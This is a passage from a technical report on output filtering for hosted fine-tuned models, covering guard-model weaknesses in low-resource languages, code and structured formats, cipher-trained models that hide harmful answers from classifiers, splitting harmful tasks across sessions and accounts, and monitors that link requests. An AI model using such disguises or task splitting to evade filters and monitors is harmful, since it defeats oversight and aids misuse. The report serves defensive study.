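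*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages with prompts based on local situations, about half of them harmful. Nearly half of the models had F1 scores of 53.1% or less, where a coin toss would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the others tended to flag harmless ones. A hosting provider therefore can't assume that a weak filter will err towards flagging too much.

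A model's weakness in a language offers some accidental protection. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were garbled or incomplete. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4% for language quality in the African languages and 74.1% in English. A customer who successfully tunes such a model for Amharic removes this protection, because any harmful answers become readable. The effect is probably small for leading commercial models. When Zhang and colleagues checked Grok, they attributed only 2.2% of responses to failure to understand the prompt.

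### Harmful programs and harmful text inside code

A program may do damage when someone runs it, or an otherwise harmless program may contain harmful prose in its comments (notes that the computer ignores) or strings (text that the program stores or displays).

To recognise a harmful program, a filter has to work out what the code does and sometimes what it is for. A script that encrypts every file in a folder could belong to a backup tool or to ransomware, depending on who holds the key. Harmful prose in a comment should be easier to recognise because it is ordinary language, but a filter may give it a low score because of the harmless code around it. Some filters, such as IBM's, don't cover coding models.

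Guard models do poorly on the code tests that exist. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a separate project from PolyGuard despite the name, measured how well they flag requests for code that it classes as biased or insecure:

| Filter | Recall, biased code | False positive rate, biased code | Recall, insecure code | False positive rate, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
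| Llama Guard 3 8B | 11.6% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 9.7% | 0.0% | 30.5% | 4.9% |
| LLM Guard | 28.6% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The smallest Llama Guard has the highest recall in the table, but it is useless here because it flags harmless and harmful requests about equally often. Azure's result is unsurprising, since Microsoft's four harm categories don't include software. When the filters checked the model's answer as well as the request, Azure's recall was zero for both kinds of code. LLM Guard's recall rose to 43.2% for biased code and stayed at about 30% for insecure code.

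Insecure code, which has weaknesses an attacker could exploit, calls for a different check from malware, which is the attacker's own tool. *PurpCode* (2025), which trains coding models to be safer, uses a program analyser to find insecure code and a language model to judge whether an answer helps with an attack. Such an analyser could also run on a tuned model's answers, but it wouldn't recognise well-written malware as harmful.

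Few open-source filters seem suited to detecting malicious code. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found only one suitable baseline for its tests, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails with the NemoGuard classifier. That classifier was also among the worst in languages other than English in the Qwen team's comparison. A customer building a coding assistant for Arabic speakers might therefore need two filters, one for code and one for Arabic.

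Test sets are improving. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) separates requests for working malicious programs from requests for harmful security knowledge, such as how a keylogger works. The bank has 1,554 requests for programs, and *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes a comparison set of 388 requests for knowledge. A provider could use the two sets to check whether its filter handles one kind of request much worse than the other. Neither set tests how filters handle prose hidden among code, and few studies measure this directly.

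### Tables, JSON, markup and encoded text

Structured formats can separate words that belong together. In a recipe laid out as a table, the ingredient may be in one column and the amount in another, so a filter has to connect the cells to understand the instruction. JSON similarly divides text among named fields, and markup, such as the tags in a web page, scatters formatting instructions through the text. In the extreme case, a standard encoding, such as the kind used to send images by email, turns data into a string of letters and digits that a filter may not be able to read at all.

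Changing only an input's format can change a classifier's decision. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026), which isn't about safety, rewrote table rows as lists, sentences, JSON or Markdown. This changed 12% to 21% of each model's classifications. Some changes may have corrected mistakes, but a safety filter this unstable would sometimes treat identical content differently because of its layout.

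*ToolRosetta* (2026) tested safety filters on commands that AI agents send to software tools, writing each command as JSON, as Python code and as a shell command, the kind a user types into a terminal. The strongest general-purpose models judged all three formats consistently, but several specialised filters didn't. TS-Guard, which was trained on JSON, fell from 0.903 to 0.829 in balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless commands. Its recall rose with shell commands, so the loss came from more false alarms. False positive rates rose by 27 to 47 percentage points in three other filters, although these had weak results to begin with and *ToolRosetta* had to adapt them to the test.

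The results for StepGuard, a newer filter from TS-Guard's developers, barely changed. Its training data paired different actions in the same context, which probably made it respond to the action rather than the syntax. If so, better training can fix much of the problem.

*SAGE* (2026) found no drop in models' safety scores when it wrapped requests in JSON or Markdown. This is only weak evidence that simple wrappers are harmless, because the study compared few pairs and tested the models' own behaviour rather than a separate filter. A command in unfamiliar syntax may also be harder to interpret than a normal sentence inside a JSON field.

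### Translating text before the filter reads it

A provider could translate a tuned model's answers into English and run an English filter on the translation. SEA-SafeguardBench tests the same filters on the same content in English and Southeast Asian languages, so its scores give a rough upper limit on the benefit. For general harms, perfect translation would raise Azure's score from 74.5 to 80.0 and Llama Guard 4's from 84.6 to 92.6. For local taboos, Azure's score would rise only from 30.2 to 37.6, because the filter fails to detect many of these harms in English too.

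Real translation would help less, and the languages that most need it tend to have the worst translators, but it may still be worthwhile. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in low-resource languages, models answered better through a translation pipeline than by responding directly in the language. That result concerns models' answers, but a filter with little training in a language could benefit for the same reason.

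Translating text before filtering it would cause delays and mistakes for legitimate customers. A mistranslated idiom could get a harmless answer blocked. Translation also works badly with streamed answers. In Amharic, for example, the verb usually comes last, so the translator would have to wait for the whole sentence. The user would either receive text in bursts or see it before the filter had checked it.

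### Training and adjusting the filter for a language

Training the filter in the customer's language avoids the translation step and gives good results. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of ten Indian languages and English. On prompts, F1 was 86.4% in English and 83.6% to 85.1% in the Indian languages. On answers, it was 84.9% in English and 81.2% to 84.1% in the Indian languages.

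Azime and colleagues trained a small filter for African languages, with 270 million weights, and report that it was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. They tested it on the same kind of data they had trained it on, which gave it an advantage over ShieldGemma and the other general filters. However, a provider with a customer who uses one of these languages needs that kind of specialisation.

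Data accounts for most of the expense. Azime and colleagues had three native speakers label every prompt in each language. To avoid this expense, *CREST* (2025) trains its classifier on 13 well-resourced languages, chosen to represent clusters of related ones, and relies on it to generalise to 100. Training on English alone seems to be a mistake, since *MrGuard* (2025) found that doing so made its filter worse in other languages.

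Instructing an existing filter to consider local norms takes far fewer resources, but it helps only some models because it can't supply cultural knowledge that a model lacks. Tasawong and colleagues instructed three general-purpose models to consider the norms of the relevant country. Gemma-SEA-LION, which was trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, gained 7.3 points on prompts about local taboos written in the local languages, while Llama 3.3 lost 2.7 points and GPT-4o lost 1.5.

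A provider can also lower the threshold for languages in which the filter's confidence is low. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. A lower threshold could catch some of the missed content without new training. It would help little with culturally ambiguous cases, because the filters they examined tended to score these as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

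A lower threshold would block more of customers' harmless text. Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which has much the same effect, raised the 8B model's F1 on Arabic toxic prompts from 43.5% to 88.4%. But on ToxicChat, an English test with more permissive labels, strict mode scored 68.9% and loose mode 82.8%. A provider should therefore set the threshold separately for each language, using harmless examples from the customer's own field.

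### Converting formats and refusing unreadable text

Code and structured output can be converted into a form that the filter handles well, much as text in a low-resource language can be translated. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) proposes using a language model to rewrite unusual requests in plain English before the served model answers them. It recommends a rewriter at least as capable as the served model, which would be expensive. The rewriting is meant to help the served model recognise requests it was trained to refuse, so it would do little for a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses them unless a separate filter also read the rewritten version.

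Ordinary software can do much of this with less computation. It can pull comments and strings out of a program, strip the tags from a web page, put each table cell next to its column heading and decode standard encodings. *ToolRosetta*'s results suggest that converting shell commands back into JSON without errors would raise TS-Guard's balanced accuracy from 0.829 back to 0.903, while StepGuard would gain almost nothing. These estimates come from comparing formats, so a provider would still need to measure the gain from a working converter.

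Conversion can lose information, so the filter should read the original as well as the converted copy. This gives it two chances to flag a harmless answer. If each reading wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and the errors were independent, the combined rate would be about 2%. In practice the errors would overlap, so the increase would be smaller. Customers would notice little else, because the application still receives the original.

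A provider could refuse to deliver text that remains unreadable after conversion. This would stop such text from passing the filter, but there seem to be no published measurements of how much harm that would prevent. It would also break legitimate products, because encoded images, compressed files and encryption keys all look like random characters, and a biology company's protein sequences might too.

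A narrower rule would suit customers with predictable output. The insurer's JSON summaries might have ten fixed fields, and only the attachments field should contain encoded data. The provider could check the other nine as ordinary text and block any encoded data in them. It would still have to decode and check the attachments, or trust the insurer about what they contain.

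## Tuned models that reword or disguise harmful answers

A customer who chooses Amharic or JSON for ordinary reasons makes harmful answers harder to filter without meaning to. Other people deliberately seek harmful answers in a disguised form that they can understand but the filter won't catch. An ordinary user has to ask for the disguise in the prompt, while a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can train the model to use it.

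### Asking for a disguise and training a model to use one

When a disguise is explained in the prompt, the filter can read the explanation. The model also has to apply unfamiliar rules while it works on the question, so it makes more mistakes.

A tuned model that has learned the disguise doesn't need it explained in the request, so the request can be short and the filter has much less evidence to judge. The provider can still check the training file for the disguise, but a file can teach harmful behaviour without containing any example that looks harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) used tuned GPT models of this kind to test AI agents that review tuned models. The training files had passed content moderation because each example was harmless on its own.

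### How much ability a disguise costs

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named the ability that a model loses when someone gets around its safeguards. Because it is hard to judge whether weapons instructions would work, they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless maths and biology questions, got around the refusals in eight ways, and marked the answers as right or wrong. If A is the model's accuracy, the tax is

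$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

The tax was as high as 92% for one method on maths and close to zero for others.

Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one prompted disguise and to 49% under another, which by this formula are taxes of 56% and 34%. These figures understate the damage, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. The model lost about 85% of its score above that level with the first disguise and about half with the second. Cunningham and colleagues explain that both disguises also obscured the request, so some of the loss may come from working out the question rather than from disguising the answer.

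Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Claude models with 28 prompting methods, 19 of which used codes. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across five science tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall.

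These figures may understate the loss an ordinary user would see, because Zhu and colleagues kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question. The loss may also be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent, some of the methods lowered its performance by an average of 40%. Still, the researchers advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

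Tuning should further reduce the loss of reasoning ability, since a model already trained to use a disguise doesn't have to work it out during each conversation. In March 2026, *Trojan-Speak* reported that a tuned model can evade strong text classifiers while losing less than 5% of its reasoning ability, compared with losses of more than 25% on reasoning tests in earlier studies of tuned models.

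This is one team's result, but it shows that a large loss isn't inevitable. The loss depends partly on the model's size. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, found that Llama 3.1 8B reasoned too poorly in a learned code to be much use to an attacker, and that the gap between coded and plain reasoning was smaller in larger models. Even the 70-billion-parameter version couldn't write harmful answers in two more complex codes. A provider that offers tuning only on small models therefore gets some protection from this loss, but the protection shrinks as it adds larger models.

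### Rewording and private conventions

Reworded answers are easier for a filter to catch than disguised ones. Suppose a classifier has learned from cookbooks to recognise bread recipes, and a tuned model writes "feed the culture, rest the mass overnight, then put it in a very hot chamber". The wording is odd, but it still contains all the instructions, so a larger classifier, or one trained on more paraphrases, could recognise the recipe.

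Suppose a customer has trained the model so that each dish on a menu stands for a step in a harmful procedure. The answer "soup, two salads, then the fish" looks like a dinner order. Even a more capable classifier can't recover the procedure from the text, because its meaning depends on a code that only the customer and the model share.

In the extreme case, a given text y is equally likely whether its hidden meaning is harmful or harmless:

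$$\Pr[y \mid \text{harmful}] = \Pr[y \mid \text{harmless}]$$

The text then gives the filter no evidence either way. If this is true of every text, the filter's recall equals its false positive rate at any threshold, as it does in Ball and colleagues' proof about input filters. More computing power doesn't help unless it lets the filter work out the convention.

Real disguises are usually less perfect. Cunningham and colleagues note that a reader could understand many disguised answers without seeing the request. A disguised answer can also look strange enough to raise suspicion even when the filter can't interpret it.

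Youstra and colleagues' experiments show how much this strangeness matters. They tuned Llama 3.1 70B to answer harmful requests in seven codes. Five produced text that looks encoded, and two hid the message in what reads as ordinary prose. The table shows the share of disguised harmful material that each monitor flagged:

| Monitor | Five codes that look encoded | First prose code | Second prose code |
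|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| A Claude Sonnet model from 2024 | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| The tuned model itself | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

The Claude monitor could have gotten its perfect scores without understanding the codes, by flagging everything that looked strange. All the disguised material in the test was harmful, and the monitor's instructions were to look for encoded messages and treat doubtful cases as unsafe.

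The tuned model did better than Claude on the prose codes, probably because it had learned the convention. But a provider can't rely on a tuned model to report on itself, because the customer could also train it to give false verdicts.

### Reading answers in context

If a model learned in training to disguise harmful answers, an exchange classifier gains little from checking the request along with the response, because the conversation may contain only a question about dinner and a list of dishes.

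A hosting provider holds the customer's training file, so it could include some of the training examples in the classifier's input alongside each conversation. This would help if the file contains translations between the disguise and plain language, but much less if every example looks innocent. The provider could instead train the classifier on the file, but the customer would then have some influence over the classifier's weights, and the classifier would no longer be fully separate.

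Reading in context breaks fewer legitimate uses than the other defences, and it can prevent mistakes. For example, the pesticide maker's training file might explain its private names for compounds, which would help the classifier recognise harmless answers. The people most likely to be wrongly blocked are those with an innocent reason to set up a code, such as a puzzle designer or a novelist whose spy sends a coded letter. Anthropic's earlier input classifier deliberately blocked these requests too.

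### Blocking text that the filter can't interpret

A provider could block any answer that its filter can't interpret, provided the filter can detect that the text is strange. Youstra and colleagues' results suggest that a capable language model can do this well. The Claude monitor flagged all the material that looked encoded, yet its accuracy was at least 99.6% on models tuned for protein questions, so it rarely mistook specialist language for a code. Its accuracy fell to 83.0% on one model tuned for general questions.

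Many customers use fine-tuning to teach a model private conventions. A retailer might tune a model to sort complaints and reply only with a code such as "B7", which its software interprets as a late delivery with a refund due. A rule that blocks everything the filter can't interpret would break this product. It could also block warehouse part numbers, a clinic's shorthand and the pesticide maker's compound names.

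If the filter can't tell which uninterpretable answers are harmful, the provider has to block or allow them all. For example, if five of 1,000 such answers a day were harmful (invented figures), blocking them all would stop those five along with 995 legitimate answers. Allowing them all would deliver the legitimate answers but let the five harmful ones through.

Length offers a partial way out. If the retailer's model chooses among 100 codes, each answer can carry at most

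$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

of information. A page of 3,000 characters of English carries very roughly 3,000 bits, so it would take about 450 of these answers to convey it. A short code could stand for a whole page that the customer already has, but the customer would then learn little from the model. A provider could therefore allow short codes and block long passages that its filter can't interpret. Customers who need long passages in their own notation could give the provider a glossary. A dishonest customer could supply a false one, though the provider could check it against the training file.

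None of this helps with a disguise that reads as normal prose, because the text shows no sign that the filter has failed to interpret it.

### Rewriting answers before delivery

Another language model could reword each answer before the customer receives it. If the hidden message depends on the exact words or their order, rewording should destroy it, even when the provider doesn't know the message is there. Rewording could therefore help against the prose disguises that the Claude monitor often missed.

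Rewriting should work much less well when the hidden message depends on the meaning of the sentences. A faithful rewrite of the menu would still list soup, two salads and fish in the same order, so the customer could still decode the message. A looser rewrite might remove the message, but it could also change the dose in a medical summary or the deadline in a legal letter. This reasoning is based on how disguises work, not on measurements, so a provider would need to test how much hidden content survives rewriting.

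Rewriting answers would cause serious problems for legitimate customers. A program may stop working after a small change in wording, and an application that expects JSON may reject a rewritten answer. Customers also pay for fine-tuning to get a particular style, which the rewriting model would partly replace with its own. The insurer, for instance, may need approved legal phrases in its letters. A provider could exempt code, structured data and fixed phrases, but it would need another way to check what they contain. Rewriting probably best suits customers who want plain information and don't care about the wording, but many of them have little reason to tune a model.

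### Reviewing samples with a stronger model

A provider can use a slower and more capable model to check a sample of answers after delivery. This can't take back an answer, but it can lead the provider to suspend the account before the customer gets many more. If the provider samples a share s of answers, and the reviewer recognises a share r of the disguised ones, the chance of catching at least one of n disguised answers is

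$$1 - (1 - s r)^n$$

Suppose the provider samples 1% of answers. If r is set to the Claude monitor's results on the two prose codes, the provider would have about a 37% or 56% chance of catching a customer who gets 100 disguised answers, and about a 4% or 8% chance of catching one who needs only ten. These estimates assume that each check is independent. A reviewer that misses a disguise once will probably keep missing it, so the true chances may be lower.

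Sampling also depends on what the provider keeps. In May 2026, according to Ansari, Google kept prompt logs for 90 days when a classifier flagged suspicious activity, and by default exempted customers with a master agreement. If a provider reviews only flagged traffic, a disguised answer that doesn't trigger the classifier will never reach the stronger model. Reviewing unflagged traffic would solve this, but a hospital or law firm may have chosen its provider because it promised not to keep conversations. Reviewing these customers' traffic would break a promise of confidentiality even if no answer were blocked.

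Auditing the tuned model avoids this conflict because the provider can write its own test questions. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an extra adapter that makes a tuned model report what it has learned. The researchers tested it on nine models that answered disguised harmful requests but behaved normally on plain-language requests. They condensed each model's replies into five suspected behaviours and counted a success if any of the five was right.

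The method succeeded in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. This is encouraging because the adapter had no training on disguised text. But the provider would still have to work out which of the five suspicions was right, and the method would presumably list five suspicions for a harmless model too.

Harmless models can also look suspicious. The test set in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* includes harmless models tuned for low-resource languages as difficult cases, and harmless tuning can have side effects that appear mildly harmful. A provider that suspended every model that looked suspicious might cut off the Ethiopian bank's Amharic assistant. Using the audit to decide which models need expert review would be safer.

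### Whether filtering is inadequate against capable customers

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy rates output filtering as deployable against ordinary users, but inadequate against adversaries of medium or high capability who can fine-tune the model. Even for ordinary users, the detailed ratings list filtering as "adequate" only against those of low capability. This is consistent with AISI finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

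The evidence Ansari cites for the fine-tuning rating doesn't establish it. Ansari argues that a customer can train the model not to trigger the filter, and cites Qi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues showed that tuning removes a model's refusals, which leaves a separate filter in place. They didn't train models to get answers past such a filter.

Later work supports the rating better. OpenAI's moderation tool missed almost everything in Youstra and colleagues' test, and *Trojan-Speak* raises the same concern about much stronger classifiers. Even if fine-tuning leaves a separate classifier unchanged, the classifier can therefore miss most of the harmful answers from a model tuned to disguise them.

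The rating is less convincing for customers who can remove refusals but can't train a good disguise. Removing refusals is cheap and easy, while Youstra and colleagues had to choose their training settings carefully to get working codes. Many customers may be able to do only the first, and a filter can still stop their plainly worded harmful answers. Ansari assigned the ratings against each type of adversary without a second rater, so the line between low and medium capability is one person's judgement.

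Ansari is more optimistic about evaluating the tuned model's capabilities. He rates this as adequate against fine-tuners at every level because it should reveal how the model has changed, but marks the rating for reconsideration, mainly because a dishonest operator could falsify the results. A hosting provider can avoid that problem by running the tests itself, but a model that behaves normally in plain language could still pass them. One of Qi and colleagues' tuned models similarly looked fairly safe on the standard test.

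## Harmful content split across passages, requests or accounts

A filter can miss harmful content, even when nobody has disguised it, if each piece it checks is harmless on its own. If a bread recipe were dangerous, for example, someone could ask ordinary-looking questions about flour, rising times and oven temperatures, then put the answers together.

Attackers already split harmful work into small tasks that look innocent. In 2025, a group did this while using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target thirty victims. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

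### What a filter can read at each level

How much of the whole a filter can read depends on how far apart the pieces are:

| Where the pieces are | What a filter that judges one exchange reads | What would reveal the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of one long exchange | Everything, if the exchange fits its input limit | The full exchange |
| Requests in one conversation | The current piece, plus any earlier turns the provider includes | The conversation history |
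| Separate conversations in one account | One piece | A record of the account |
| Several accounts | One piece | Links between the accounts |
| Models from several providers | One piece at most | A record that no single provider has |

Cunningham and colleagues found that pieces of harmful content split within one exchange often become recognisable when the model combines them in its answer. An exchange classifier can then catch them. Microsoft's input filter has less context, because it checks only the latest message in a chat for the four main harms.

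Harmful content is harder to detect when it is split across separate conversations. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave three recent guard models the parts of harmful tasks one at a time, and the models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. The researchers had designed each part to be harmless alone, so those labels weren't really mistakes.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured the effect of splitting two harmful tasks into parts, using nine models. The share of successful runs rose from 18.7% with a single prompt to 26% with several turns of one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions, though two of the models showed no meaningful rise. The models also refused less often when the parts were in separate sessions, so part of the increase comes from avoiding refusals that fine-tuning may already have removed.

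### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can combine several weak signals into a running score. For each request, it estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the request is to come from a misuser than from an ordinary user. If the requests are independent, the monitor can multiply the ratios:

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr[x_i \mid \text{misuser}]}{\Pr[x_i \mid \text{ordinary user}]}$$

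Suppose, using invented numbers, that each part of a harmful task is three times as likely to come from a misuser as from a legitimate user, and that the alarm needs a ratio of 50. A filter that judges each part alone gets a ratio of 3 every time, so it never triggers the alarm. A running score that multiplies the ratios goes from 3 to 9, 27 and 81, so the fourth part triggers the alarm.

If one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, a ratio of 81 raises the odds that a given user is a misuser from 1:9,999 to 81:9,999, a probability of about 0.8%. More than 99% of the accounts with this score would be innocent, so an alarm at this level justifies a closer look at an account but is a poor reason to suspend it.

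The threshold does limit false alarms. If the ratios are correct, at most one ordinary user in 50 will ever reach a score of 50, however many requests they send. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar products to detect players who depart from an expected strategy in a repeated game. There, each ratio takes into account what has already happened:

$$\frac{\Pr[x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \text{misuser}]}{\Pr[x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \text{ordinary user}]}$$

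This matters because real requests aren't independent. A toxicologist who asks how a toxin breaks down will probably ask next how to store it, and then how to measure it. Suppose that after the first question, a misuser has a 60% chance of asking each further question and an honest user has a 50% chance. The first question still has a ratio of 3, but each later one has a ratio of only 1.2. Four questions then give

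$$3 \times 1.2^3 \approx 5.2$$

rather than 81, and it would take 17 questions to reach 50. A monitor that kept multiplying by three would give the toxicologist a score of 81 after four questions. It would also exceed the limit of one false alarm per 50 users, particularly among customers in technical fields.

### Monitors that follow a conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much a monitor gains from reading earlier turns. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. They also made versions of the harmful tasks with unrelated requests mixed in. The language model Gemma 4 acted as an AI agent carrying out the requests and also simulated the agent's tools.

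The monitors were language models that rated suspicion from 1 to 10. The table gives results for monitors that also ran on Gemma 4, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A flag counts as well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the overall goal.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Recall | Harmful conversations with a well-timed first flag |
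|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |

Letting the monitor read the whole conversation cut the share of harmful tasks it missed from 21.6% to about 5%. But most of the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early block can still prevent the harm, though the provider would have little evidence to show a customer who complained.

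A false positive rate of 10% would also be far too high for blocking ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat conversations, although Pramod and colleagues' harmless conversations were probably harder to classify than WildChat's. Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the monitors would work against a deliberate adversary.

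Rereading a long conversation at every turn takes a lot of computing, so a provider might prefer to store a compact score. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combine three signals at each turn *t*: how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject (D), how much sensitive information it has accumulated (I), and how quickly the model's refusals are becoming rarer (C):

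$$\text{score}(t) = \alpha D(t) + \beta I(t) + \gamma C(t), \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma = 1$$

The refusal signal would be useless for a tuned model that never refuses, because its refusal rate stays at zero throughout.

The weighted sum did only slightly better than chance on the researchers' own test, with an AUC of about 0.60 compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. A small trained network reached 0.919 on 972 conversations with prompts written by people. Two guard models that read the full transcript were tested on the same conversations. Qwen3Guard's 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.997, and Llama Guard 3's 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.695. When a guard model can reach 0.997, the main argument for a compact score is its lower cost.

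### Monitors that follow an account

When the parts of a harmful request are in separate conversations, the monitor needs a record of the account's activity. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) splits biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse into parts, then tests whether a classifier can distinguish them from the parts of similar questions that models answer.

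Llama Guard 3 did little better than chance on single prompts, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same kind raised the AUC to 0.76. A language model's internal activations for the parts of refused questions also looked much like those for ordinary research questions, which supports the worry about toxicologists.

The researchers then stored each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, from as many as 400, and had a classifier judge them together. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but the much larger Llama-3-70B improved from 0.71 to 0.86. Stored history seems to help most when a capable model reads it. Keeping the most suspicious prompts rather than the latest ones also stops harmless requests from pushing older evidence out of the record. But false positives rose considerably when harmful users sent mostly harmless requests.

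Isak and Dressman argue that a single score is the wrong record to keep. A login page or some code for sending email becomes incriminating only when the same person also has the other components of a phishing kit. Their monitor, Magnet, therefore keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained. An expert lists the components of each kind of attack, and the monitor marks which ones a session produced in a vector v of zeros and ones. It then adds them to the user's inventory I:

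$$I_t = I_{t-1} \lor v_t$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a component stays in the inventory once any session has produced it. The monitor flags the user when the inventory contains at least a chosen fraction of the components of any one attack. If an attack has four components and the fraction is 75%, the third component triggers the flag.

This avoids one of the errors in the toxicology example, because ten questions about the same component count only once. But the inventory never shrinks, so a web developer who builds a login page in March, writes email code in June and drafts a password-reset message in October could end up with much of a phishing kit. The list also can't cover attacks the experts didn't think of.

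### Monitors that link accounts

Magnet assumes that a person misusing the service keeps to one user ID. The monitor developed by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues instead compares requests from different accounts. It first uses an ordinary monitor to score how suspicious each request is. It then turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and matches it to clusters of earlier requests from all accounts. When a cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

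The researchers hid split cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a monitor that linked conversations caught 65.8% of campaigns, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each conversation alone. Both wrongly blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. When the ratio was ten to one, the linked monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, while the other caught 75% at a similar false positive rate.

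These gains are useful but modest. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, so an attacker may already have obtained a good deal before that block. Real traffic could contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the advantage narrows as that number grows. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day (an invented figure) would wrongly block 14,700 of them.

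Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings spent two months attacking it, and the researchers used the weaknesses the testers found to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts. No such monitor can track someone who sends parts of a harmful request to different companies' models, unless the companies share records.

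### What fine-tuning changes

An ordinary user who wants to split a harmful task has to plan the parts and word each request so that the model answers it. A customer could instead train a model to answer in small parts. Short requests would then be enough, as they are with a trained disguise.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much this would help a misuser. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that splitting a question gave less accurate answers than asking it directly when the model was willing to answer the whole question. Training might reduce that loss of accuracy, as it seems to do for disguised answers, but this is a guess.

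Many honest customers also want short, partial answers. A maths tutor might give one hint at a time, and a repair assistant might describe one step and wait. A provider therefore can't treat such answers as a sign of misuse. But before deployment, it could run test conversations with the tuned model and then run the filter on the combined answers.

Hosted fine-tuning gives the provider another way to link requests. Everyone who uses a tuned model sends requests to the same customer's deployment, so the provider can keep a record for the model as well as for each account. To avoid a shared record, the customer would have to train another copy under a different account, which the provider could look for by comparing training files.

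One deployment may serve thousands of people, so a pharmacy chain's assistant might supply every component of something dangerous in a week without giving any one person more than one. To tell these people apart, the provider needs user identifiers from the pharmacy chain, but a dishonest customer of the provider could invent them.

### History, identity and human review

All these monitors need stored history, but under a contract for zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. A split task can therefore pass through and leave no history for a monitor to use.

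According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, with temporary exceptions for some customers. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt even from this rule. Keeping only flagged traffic works poorly for split content because the parts that look harmless are never recorded. Keeping everything for 30 days is much better, though the early parts of a longer campaign will still be gone.

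Linking accounts requires some knowledge of who owns them. Ansari points out that identity checks designed for a few large customers who train models are harder to apply to huge numbers of small, automated requests. Developers also have a commercial incentive to offer less monitoring or data retention, because users may prefer more privacy (*Asymmetry by Design*, 2025).

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to combine monitoring with privacy. OpenAI's planned system would look for patterns across related interactions while customers control either the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff would receive only the category and severity of an alert, which they could use to decide whether to act against the account. This would protect confidential material but make human review harder. If most alerts concern innocent people, as in the example with a ratio of 81, a reviewer needs the conversation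 to tell a toxicologist from a poisoner, and OpenAI would have to rely on whatever the customer chose to share.

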